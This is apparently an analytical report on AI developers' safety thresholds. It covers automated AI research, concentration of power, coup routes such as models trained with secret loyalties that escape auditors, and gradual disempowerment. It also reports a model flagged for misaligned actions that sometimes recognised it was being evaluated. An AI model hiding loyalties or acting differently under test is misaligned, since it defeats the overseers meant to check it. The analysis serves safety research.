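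The test is still a reason for caution about the forecast. If AI mainly speeds up the implementation of human ideas, the gains could level off once implementation takes almost no time. Further acceleration would then depend on models learning to choose good ideas, which they did poorly in this test.

### What followed from the finding

Anthropic's policy for this threshold includes a plan called "eyes on everything". The company would record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments that would include examining the models' internal workings. Its own testers should become better at finding jailbreaks than all participants in its established reward programmes combined. Zinner links the record-keeping to a warning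 in the prospectus that Anthropic could lose sight of some of its own processes as Claude does more of the work.

The policy's stricter consequences are a requirement for outside review and a promise to delay development if competitors are well behind. Both refer to a model that has passed the threshold. The determination of 10 November was about the company's progress and did not identify such a model, so neither commitment clearly took effect that day, although METR had already reviewed the August report.

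Anthropic's immediate response was modest. It wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that further reports would follow. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share for 825 million shares, so the offering was still going ahead.

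Anthropic had made one relevant statement before the determination. According to 杨, it told investors in the amendment of 2 November that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible, and that it was considering changing its policy to preserve human control.

In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the AI industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the original prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also reads "closing the loop", in which AI systems build their own successors, as the core of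 its business plan, and notes that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. A company with that plan has a strong reason to respond to the threshold with more monitoring instead of a pause.

The same acceleration at another company could have led to a different announcement. A doubling caused mostly by AI would probably reach Google's acceleration level, but even the threefold acceleration at the top of METR's range would be well below the fivefold acceleration in OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical. OpenAI's baseline is also slightly ambiguous. If nostalgebraist's dates are right, the company's models were improving about twice as fast at the end of 2024 as at the beginning, so the acceleration needed to reach Critical depends on which part of the year it uses as the baseline.

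## What the schemes say about concentration of power

If AI doubles the rate of progress at one company but not at its rivals, that company will soon have much stronger models than anyone else. The thresholds for automated research are therefore a natural place to address concentration of power. Anthropic mentions the danger explicitly in that context and Google does so more vaguely, but none of the three companies has a separate threshold for it.

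The companies may still take the risk seriously despite the omission. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that losing control of alignment or concentrating too much power could derail AI progress (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*).

### What each company has written

Anthropic comes closest to covering concentration of power. Its threshold for automated research applies to fields in which fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic recommends that a developer that passes the threshold make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not get much help from its models in causing a catastrophe. The argument has to cover internal tools, which are often less restricted than public products, and the possibility that someone modifies a model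 without permission. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy that nobody, "up to and including the company's CEO", can easily get around.

Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry but does not promise to do it alone. Its own plan relies more on detection. AI systems would search its development records for suspicious activity by insiders, and for training data or methods that conflict with the public constitution describing how Claude should behave. The second check could catch someone training a model to serve a hidden purpose.

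Detection helps only if the warning reaches someone who can act on it. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and if a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. The policy has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive.

Google writes that "misalignment, misuse and structural risks" may become severe at its thresholds for automated research. "Structural risks" usually means harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single culprit. That would include a gradual shift of power but not a deliberate seizure of power by an executive.

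Google considers ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, sufficient against insiders at its misuse thresholds. This is plausible for a junior employee who wants to make a weapon, but less so for a senior executive, who has already passed the checks and may decide who gets access. At the threshold for accelerated research, Google recommends stronger security that may include measures to prevent "unilateral access". Such measures could stop a person acting alone from copying the weights, but an executive might not need to copy a model that the company already lets them use.

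OpenAI does not mention concentration of power among its tracked or research categories. To see whether its five criteria leave room for the risk, consider a coup in which ten people use AI to take over a government with almost no violence:

- **Plausible:** The coup would probably pass, because Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have described how AI could make one possible.
- **Measurable:** Tests can measure some of the skills involved, such as hacking, but no test of a model shows who controls it.
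- **Severe:** The coup might fail, because OpenAI counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. Permanently losing an elected government is not on the list.
- **Net new:** The coup would pass if ten people could not have managed it with the tools of 2021. Coups are old, but OpenAI also considers who could carry out the harm and at what cost.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** The coup would pass if AI systems then kept the new rulers in power.

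OpenAI could widen its definition of harm so that concentration of power could qualify as severe, but measurement is a more serious problem. Even the Critical level for self-improvement, which mentions the danger of losing human control over an AI system, does not specify which humans should have control, so a model that perfectly obeyed one executive would arguably still be under human control.

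The risk tiers in OpenAI's separate framework for regulators do not cover concentration of power either.

### Why Anthropic once excluded insiders

Anthropic's recommendation about chief executives is a large change from its position in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under the influence of a state.

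For weapons, Anthropic reasoned that the few employees who could steal a model mattered little compared with the many people who might jailbreak it. For the automation of entry-level research, it worried instead that AI systems might commit sabotage inside the company, which does not require stealing the weights.

Both reasons make sense for the models Anthropic had in mind. If a model gives each attacker only a small chance of causing a disaster, a few more attackers add little risk. But if a model can do the work of thousands of researchers or hackers, one person with unrestricted access could be a serious danger. The 2026 recommendation applies to these much more capable models, so it does not contradict the earlier exclusion.

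The two rules differ in force, though. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to have ASL-3 security in place before deploying a model past the threshold. Anthropic recommends the broader 2026 protection against insiders but does not guarantee it.

### Why the size of a lead matters

A threshold for helping novices make weapons can apply to one model regardless of what other companies have, but concentration of power depends on who leads, how far ahead they are, who has access to the best models, and who can restrain those people. If every government and large company had equally strong AI, they might restrain each other, however capable the AI was.

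Anthropic's example of yearly progress can illustrate how much a lead is worth. The numbers are not estimates of any real company's advantage. If effective scale-up is *S*-fold a year and one company is *m* months ahead, its advantage is

*A* = *S*^(*m*/12).

At the ordinary rate in the example, *S* is 9, and at double the rate it is 81. The same lead in months is then worth the following:

| Lead | Advantage at the ordinary rate | Advantage at double the rate |
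|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.44-fold |
| 4 months | 2.1-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 12 months | 9-fold | 81-fold |

The table assumes that both companies progress at the same rate, so the leader stays the same number of months ahead. If only one company doubles its rate, the gap keeps growing. Two companies that start level would be 9-fold apart after a year, because one would have scaled up 81-fold and the other 9-fold.

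Now imagine two worlds in which a company crosses the same research threshold:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of progress | Doubled | Doubled |
| Lead over the nearest rival | 1 month | 12 months |
| Advantage | 1.44-fold | 81-fold |
| Who can use the best model | Many customers | A few executives |
| Who can check them | Rivals with similar models and outside evaluators | Nobody with a comparable model |

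The threshold gives the same warning in both worlds, but a takeover by the leading company is a much greater danger in World B. Misuse may be a greater danger in World A, because more people there have access to a dangerous model.

Effective scale-up measures power only indirectly. An 81-fold advantage might give a company a decisive military technology or only somewhat better software. Leads can also shrink when rivals copy a method or steal a model. Davidson and colleagues note that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year, which made it easier for others to catch up.

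They nevertheless expect automated research to make short leads more important. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three recent years' worth of progress in the first four months after full automation. At the example's rate of 9-fold per year, a four-month lead would then be worth 9 × 9 × 9 = 729-fold. They compare such a lead with the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

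In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Competition can keep one company from getting far ahead, but it does less to narrow the gap between AI companies and everyone else. If several equally advanced companies progressed at the doubled rate and released their best models six months late, each would still have a 9-fold advantage over the public.

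### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Anthropic does have a rule that combines capability with relative position. Appendix A of its policy sets out what it will do about "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for automated AI research. The commitments depend on where its competitors are:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
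| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| Some competitors have such models but cannot make that argument | No promise to delay |

Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost, though Anthropic will not necessarily delay. This commitment applies whether or not Anthropic has a highly capable model.

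The first commitment relies on a lead giving the company time to work on safety. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and is six months ahead of everyone else. It could spend several months working on its safeguards and still be first. If a rival caught up after four months, the commitment would lapse even if the work was unfinished, because Anthropic would no longer have a significant lead.

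This also limits concentration of power, because a delay lets rivals catch up and because the strong argument Anthropic requires must follow its industry-wide recommendations, including the one about insiders. A clear leader would therefore have to show that its own chief executive could not easily misuse the model. This demanding condition applies when the chief executive would have the greatest advantage over everyone else.

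Anthropic itself decides whether it is ahead, which weakens its promise to pause. It admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. Rivals keep their strongest models secret, so "clear evidence" that none of them is close may be very hard to get. A company that is unsure and wants to keep going can reasonably conclude that the promise does not apply. The policy allows Anthropic to pause in other situations but does not require it to.

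Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a leading company can more effectively push others towards good safety practices, though he acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. On this view, giving up a lead has a downside for safety as well as for profits. Outsiders cannot easily test this argument, and it would appeal to any leading company, whether or not that company's influence was good.

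On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, chiefly to improve security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If the six-week delay held up all of Anthropic's progress, it would set the company back by a factor of about 1.3 at the ordinary rate in the example, or 1.7 at double that rate. The actual setback is probably smaller, because other research can continue during the delay.

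### How a small group could seize power

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills useful for taking power, including weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They identify three ways such AI would make coups easier.

A few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI. A company could withhold its strongest models from the public for safety reasons, then restrict employees' access as AI took over their work. The chief executive might keep full access by arguing that restrictions made the job harder. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a leading company could run millions or billions of copies of its AI systems by 2030 if the systems were as efficient as human brains. Such a workforce could design weapons or plan a political campaign without any human employees who might alert the public.

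AI systems might also be openly loyal to one leader, such as a head of state who has used them to replace soldiers and officials. A coup may not require control of the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

Finally, AI systems might have secret loyalties. An executive could have AI systems that do AI research make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and that generation would do the same to its successors. An army might then buy robots that passed every test but obeyed the executive during a coup.

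One objection is that auditors could find the hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that detection need not be harder than concealment, and that training data might contain clear signs of tampering. When they wrote in 2025, secretly inserting a sophisticated loyalty into a prominent model would have been very difficult. They worry more about the time when AI does most of the development, because few people would be watching and auditors might have to rely on much weaker AI than the company's own.

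AI models have since gained some of the relevant skills. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model reduces the number of people needed to disrupt important digital systems at a critical moment. Its author expects rivals, and eventually open models, to catch up quickly. That would shrink the leader's advantage but give many more small groups the means to attempt this, so spreading a capability does not reliably make coups less likely.

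### Losing influence without a coup

Power could also shift without anyone trying to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI, without any single transformative advance in capability, could erode people's influence over important social systems until the loss becomes an existential catastrophe.

People can influence companies and governments partly because these institutions need their work, taxes and cooperation. Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. Over twenty years, AI systems take over most jobs, and that share falls to 10% while taxes on a few AI companies make up the difference. Citizens can still vote, but the government now has a stronger financial reason to please those companies. Each year's change might be too small to cause alarm.

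*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a harsher version of this process, in which widespread use of AI displaces people from economically viable jobs until they can't afford basic necessities. The paper presents the risk as unintentional and spread across many actors, which makes it harder to identify a developer whose safeguards could have prevented it.

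Gradual disempowerment concentrates power if the owners of AI gain what other people lose. If AI systems instead end up running institutions in ways that nobody controls, humans in general have lost power and no group of people has gained it. This second outcome is closer to a loss of control, even if no individual system is badly misaligned.

The likelihood of either outcome depends on whether the trends continue. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Twenty years would also give voters and governments time to respond, for example by taxing AI companies or spreading their ownership more widely. But they would have to act while people still had enough influence to insist on it.

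### Which thresholds would give warning

The existing thresholds would detect some of the skills that these scenarios require, but very little about who controls them:

| Route to power | What it requires | Thresholds that might give warning | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive access | Expert skill at strategy, weapons, hacking, persuasion or AI research | Thresholds for automated research, weapons and cyberattacks; Google's for manipulation | Who has access, and how far behind everyone else is |
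| Secret loyalties | AI that can do most AI research and hide its purpose | Thresholds for automated research; Google's TCL for stealth | Whether someone has given the model a hidden loyalty |
| Open loyalty to one leader | AI systems that can replace soldiers and officials | None directly | Which institutions use the systems, and whose orders they follow |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI that competes with people at many jobs, and widespread adoption | None directly | Changes in employment, taxation and political influence |

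The hacking thresholds are also relevant to coups. OpenAI associates attacks on military systems with its Critical level. Davidson and colleagues describe how such attacks could lead to a coup if armies have already deployed robots that an attacker could take over. The threshold would mark the hacking capability, but the danger would also depend on how many robots the army had.

The most conspicuous gap is that none of the companies has a threshold for strategic ability, even though a model that gave excellent political and military advice would be very useful to someone planning a coup. The persuasion category that OpenAI dropped was a partial substitute, since its Critical level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on certain beliefs.

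The Levels of AGI would be more useful for anticipating gradual disempowerment, since they measure performance across a wide range of tasks. But their autonomy table lists concentration of power as a risk only at the level where AI is fully autonomous. A company could replace most of its staff well before that, with a few people supervising AI systems that do nearly all the work.

### Should companies leave this risk to the law?

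Companies have good reasons to leave concentration of power out of their frameworks. A company's policy is a weak restraint on its own leaders. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, although the board has to approve them. Competition law, constitutional limits and independent courts exist partly because powerful people are bad at restraining themselves.

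Governments also have remedies that companies lack. Davidson and colleagues want rules that prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup, and recommend that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers. A company can refuse to sell to an army but cannot reorganise its chain of command. For gradual disempowerment, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise concludes that much of the work would have to happen downstream, by managing AI's place in society and meeting people's economic needs.

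Efforts to prevent coups could also be abused. In a comment on the report by Davidson and colleagues, a user of the forum LessWrong suggested that leaders could use the fear of a coup to justify installing allies at AI companies. A company that appointed itself the judge of which governments were legitimate would also have a great deal of power.

The companies support a larger role for government. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for common rules on transparency and accountability, and for stronger public institutions to test models. Amodei proposes legislation that would provide for embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators would be more likely than an ordinary regulator to notice that an executive had unmonitored access to a powerful model. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

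But a law may come too late to stop a secret loyalty that someone inserted into a model years earlier, inside a company, before any government bought it. Only the developer has complete records of how it trained the model. Someone has to keep those records and restrict access during development, which the frameworks already govern.

Relying on the law is especially risky if the head of state is trying to seize power, so Davidson and colleagues want companies and governments to check each other. A company could build a military model with limits that a president could not remove alone, and government inspectors could check the company's models for hidden loyalties to its executives. Both checks are imperfect, but anyone trying to seize power would have to get past both.

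A similar question arose over persuasion, where OpenAI argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi agreed that society had to respond but denied that this let OpenAI "off the hook". The same reply works for concentration of power, at least for the parts that a developer controls.

Current law may also leave much of the gap open, since even the framework OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements has no tier for concentration of power. If lawmakers continue to base their rules on company frameworks while companies leave this risk to lawmakers, both could fail to set a threshold for it.

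The case for leaving the risk to law is strongest for gradual disempowerment, where developers have no obvious point at which to intervene. It is much weaker for misuse by a company's leaders, which companies could address now by requiring an independent check on executives' access whenever a model crosses a research threshold. They could do this without first working out how to measure the distribution of power in a country.

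### Applying the four tests to power

Anthropic's threshold for automated research partly passes the first test because it includes the balance of power as a concern. But the threshold also covers the acceleration of every other threat, so crossing it would not indicate a risk of concentrated power in particular. Google's reference to structural risks is less specific, and OpenAI's thresholds do not mention concentration of power.

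By checking access logs, assessors could fairly easily agree on who used a company's strongest model and whether the usual restrictions applied, provided nobody has tampered with the logs. They would find it much harder to establish the size of the company's lead, because they would need to compare unreleased models from several companies that don't want to share them.

Crossing a research threshold can coincide with an increase in the risk of concentrated power, because faster progress makes each month of a lead more valuable. But if two close rivals cross it in the same month, the balance between them may hardly change. Power could also become far more concentrated without anyone crossing the threshold, for instance if a government merged the leading AI projects or let one person command a large force of military robots.

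Security that protects a model from theft also helps its owners keep an exclusive advantage. Restricted access creates the same conflict. Restrictions on insiders address the danger of concentrated power more directly, and Anthropic is the only one of the three companies that recommends applying them to the chief executive.

In July 2026, Anthropic dropped its requirement to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance. At least 200 employees must now receive the full version, and the others get one with minimal redactions. The company said some information had become too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grew. Limiting who can read the full reports makes a leak less likely, but it also means fewer people could notice if the company's leaders were hiding something.

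## Whether the thresholds have been crossed in an order that marks stages

Between May 2025 and early December 2026, the companies declared thresholds crossed first for biological weapons, then for hacking and finally for automated research. The order looks a little like a progression from misuse towards the other dangers. The main declarations, including near-crossings, were:

| Date | Company and model | Threshold | Danger it names | Basis |
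|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Help with known types of weapon | Misuse | Not ruled out |
| June 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alert threshold for cyberattacks | Misuse | Tests reached the alert level |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | Misuse | Not ruled out |
| August 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold for weapons | Misuse | Tests reached the alert level |
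| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3 Codex | High, cybersecurity | Mainly misuse | Treated as crossed, as a precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Misuse and misalignment | Not ruled out |
| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic, its models of 15 July | Automated research | Faster arrival of every threat | Near-crossing, with the speed-up put just below twofold |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Misuse and misalignment | Shown in tests |
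| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, its overall progress | Automated research | Faster arrival of every threat | Expected from future models |

Only one full crossing, Astra's in September, was based on a capability that testers had demonstrated. OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

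OpenAI's first High designation for hacking was also cautious. In its September announcement about Astra, OpenAI said it had "treated as" High a model from February. According to the website AI Productivity, the safeguards began with GPT-5.3 Codex, a model for programmers. Google's two entries are weaker still because they record only alerts.

The table covers the leading models and omits tests in which a model stayed below a threshold. In August 2025, a month after the ChatGPT agent decision, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, OpenAI simulated an attacker by training a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold in either area.

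### Do the dangers come one after another?

The dates seem to fit a sequence in which misuse comes first, then misalignment, then concentration of power. The 2025 entries all concern misuse, Astra's designation added unauthorised actions by the model, and the November finding concerns a capability that Anthropic links to the global balance of power.

But three capabilities are a very small sample. If weapons, hacking and research had crossed their thresholds in random order, there would have been a one in six chance of getting this order. The labels also favor the theory. No entry concerns a threshold for misalignment alone, and none of the companies has a threshold for concentration of power. The November entry could equally be counted as a warning about misuse, since faster research would make every threat arrive sooner.

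Concentration of power could plausibly come late. Ball (2026) calls it the largest and most serious category of risk in the long run in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a personal post for OpenAI's Strategic Futures team. Rulers will stop needing soldiers, officials and taxpayers only when autonomous systems can supply the force and data centres can supply the revenue, which requires extensive deployment as well as capable models.

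However, Ball does not expect the other dangers to go away in the meantime. In the same post, Ball warns that any malicious individual could easily harm millions of people, and that superintelligent AI could become "untethered" from human control. A strict sequence would require the risk of misuse to recede as the risk of misalignment grew. OpenAI did not act as if this had happened, since it strengthened its protections against both before releasing Astra.

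### Accumulation

The table fits better with the view that dangers accumulate. A model that learns to break into computers still has its knowledge of biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes tests for all three of the company's tracked categories. The tests extend to the Critical threshold for weapons and hacking, and to High for self-improvement.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because companies announce when a model crosses a threshold but have little occasion to announce that a danger has faded. If software makers began repairing flaws faster than AI systems could exploit them, the risk from hacking might fall for years without adding an entry to the table. The table therefore shows that capabilities are accumulating, but not whether the risks are accumulating too.

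A danger can grow even as its share of the total danger shrinks, which matters for anyone setting priorities. Suppose the expected harm from misuse rises from 4 units to 6 while the expected harm from misalignment rises from 1 to 6. Misuse falls from 80% of the total to 50%. Someone who took this for the end of a "misuse stage" might relax the safeguards against misuse just as it had become more dangerous.

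### Automated research as a common cause

A third possibility is that automated research raises all three dangers together. It would bring weapons and hacking capabilities sooner and make each month of a company's lead more valuable. It could also make misalignment worse. Anthropic warns, in a passage quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, that if AI systems fully design their own successors, rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood".

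Suppose a fault appears in 1 task in 1,000 and becomes 50% more common with each generation of models. After ten generations it would appear in about 58 tasks in 1,000, because 1.5^10 is about 58. Researchers might correct the fault along the way, but they would have less time to study each generation. Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* says the company has not yet reached the point where AI designs its successors autonomously.

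If this account is right, crossings of different thresholds should begin to come closer together in time as research speeds up. Anthropic's November finding was less than four weeks old in early December, so it is too early to check this prediction against it.

The earlier dates offer only mixed support. METR traced the start of Anthropic's acceleration to late 2025, and in 2026 OpenAI's models took about seven months to go from High to Critical in hacking. But these are different companies, and the table has no matching second step for weapons. Hacking may simply be easier to improve, since a model can practise many times and get an immediate result from each attempt.

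Astra is also a reason to doubt that the dangers always rise together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as its predecessor, Sol. Astra was more capable of doing damage and its reasoning was harder to monitor, but it was observed misbehaving less often, so the overall misalignment risk could have risen or fallen.

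Six days after publication, OpenAI qualified this result by saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Its tests had also found that Astra sometimes recognised when it was being evaluated. Both points make the improvement weaker evidence that misalignment risk had fallen, though neither shows that the improvement was false.

The common-cause account has the clearest mechanism, but there is almost no record yet to test it against. The accumulation account requires the fewest assumptions, so it is safer to rely on for now.

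### The thresholds had to exist first

A company can't declare a threshold crossed before writing it, and this alone could produce much of the order in the table. Anthropic had a threshold for weapons from the start, in 2023. Williams and Freund note that it added its threshold for misaligned systems, then called "high-stakes sabotage", only in February 2026, so it could not have declared that threshold crossed in 2025, regardless of how any Claude model behaved.

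The gaps in the table are just as important. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the hacking skill of its Mythos models produced no entry, although Astra's produced two. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, a month before the table begins. If Anthropic had kept its 2023 threshold for autonomous replication, misalignment might have appeared much earlier, which would have changed the apparent sequence.

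Google DeepMind has published two new versions of its framework since the summer of 2025, so its two alerts refer to thresholds in an older version. If a model later crosses a threshold with the same name, that might not mean quite the same thing.

Companies also revise thresholds when their models get close to them. Until February 2026, the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for AI research covered any model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely. Anthropic had promised an "affirmative case" for any such model, a full explanation of how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It removed both the threshold and the promise in the same month that it struggled to determine whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do that job.

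If Anthropic had kept the old threshold, it might have declared a crossing in AI research well before November, perhaps before OpenAI's Critical designation for hacking. That would have reversed the last two steps in the table. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but the change affects the dates just as much whether or not it was justified.

Precaution has the opposite effect and can make the recorded dates too early. A novice may not have been able to make a weapon with AI until much later than May 2025, or may still be unable to.

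### When the threshold moves and the risk doesn't

Rewording a threshold can immediately create or remove a crossing. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy in February 2026. A model that gives a novice serious help with a radiological weapon, but none with a biological or chemical one, could have crossed Anthropic's weapons threshold in January and been below it in March, even though its users and abilities had not changed.

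Anthropic gave no reason for the policy change. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to think these weapons were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, it had changed its estimate of a danger that was the same in both months.

The reverse happens when more people use a model, or use it in new ways. The safeguards for High hacking capability first applied to a model for programmers. According to AI Productivity, OpenAI then extended them to GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model in ChatGPT. If attackers make 10 attempts a year with a specialised tool, each with a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.1 a year. If a more accessible product leads to 200 attempts a year with the same chance of success, the expected number rises to 2, even if the new model is no better at hacking.

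Astra's use has widened in a similar way. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card covering "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. The appendix describes them as built on existing capabilities. An agent that works around the clock has more chances to take an unwanted action than a chatbot that waits for questions, so exposure can grow while the model's capability level stays the same.

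Theft could change the risk even more abruptly. OpenAI limits the misuse of Astra partly by monitoring users and restricting risky accounts. A thief who ran the weights on private computers would avoid both, and could train the model to stop refusing. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of the model to make such a theft harder. A successful theft would suddenly increase the danger, but the date of the Critical designation would still be 1 September.

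A rival's release can have the same effect. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI compared it with existing open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models, unmodified, scored close to the version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI had deliberately made more dangerous. This supported releasing the model, because it would add little to what was already available. It also means that earlier releases had made most of this ability public without any OpenAI model crossing a threshold.

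### Measuring how much research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three indicators that are more continuous than thresholds: how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Campbell (2026) reported the figure for the first in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

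Such a share has an advantage over a threshold because observers can follow it from month to month. A rise from 26% to 40% would be visible even if Anthropic thought that nothing had crossed a threshold. But it would not show how fast the research was going, because AI might lead the easiest quarter of the work while people remained the bottleneck on the rest. The share also depends on how Anthropic distinguishes leading a piece of work from helping with it.

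Oversight is the more useful measure for misalignment, especially in combination with AI's share of the work. Suppose AI leads 26% of the research and people properly check 90% of what it does. The unchecked part is then 2.6% of all research:

0.26 × 0.10 = 0.026.

If AI's share doubles to 52% and people check only 80% of it, the unchecked part becomes

0.52 × 0.20 = 0.104,

or 10.4%, which is four times as much. (The oversight figures are invented.) A sharp rise in this number would be a reasonable sign that a new stage had begun, because it would mean that AI was developing its successors with much less human knowledge of what it was doing.

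Figures on computing power could help resolve the dispute over why Anthropic sped up. Tadepalli's explanation would look stronger if the computing power available for experiments had grown as fast as researchers' output, but if that power had barely grown, METR would have a better case for crediting AI with most of the speedup. The figures might also help in assessing concentration of power, if they separated the company's own use from what it sells to customers.

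The main difficulty is verification. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that information on automated research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies, and that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the trend. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor these metrics. This would make the numbers more trustworthy, but other companies would have to publish comparable ones before anyone could date a stage for the whole industry.

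### A shared limit based on prediction

OpenAI's proposal is more ambitious because it would replace each company's private thresholds with a common one. In September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already said he hoped developers would slow down voluntarily until they agreed on "shared safety bars" (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026). In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), he suggested how to measure where those bars should be.

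If a model gives probability *q* to each token that actually comes next in a text, its perplexity over *T* tokens is

exp(−(1/*T*) × Σ log *q*).

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Pachocki argues that most unexpected new abilities come from better prediction, so perplexity can show general progress even when nobody knows which ability will come next. A test for biological weapons, by contrast, can only detect a danger that someone has thought of.

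*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Pachocki doesn't know what the capabilities will be. He proposes that developers agree not to pass certain limits until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading models' written reasoning.

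Comparing perplexity across companies would need care. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. One splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.77, while the other splits it into 1,600 and has a log-perplexity of 0.63, so they fall on opposite sides of Pachocki's range. Dividing the loss by the number of words would give both 1.0. OpenAI researchers replied that such an adjustment was not hard, which seems right.

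What happens after a model's initial training on text is harder to allow for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of the progress in that period came from training after that initial stage, including training that taught models to reason. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

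Perplexity would therefore have been a poor guide to the entries in the table. It hardly changed in the period when OpenAI first applied its High safeguards for biology. It did improve around the time of the first High designation for hacking, but two cases don't establish much. Mowshowitz also reports concerns that OpenAI used little held-out text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

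Perplexity also has a more basic mathematical problem. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that it does not always give the more accurate model a better score, because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose one model gets nine out of ten yes-or-no questions right and always gives its answer a probability of 99.9%. Its single mistake raises its perplexity to about 2.0. Another model gets only eight right but gives each answer a probability of 80%, for a perplexity of about 1.65. Lower perplexity is better, so the second model scores better despite making twice as many mistakes.

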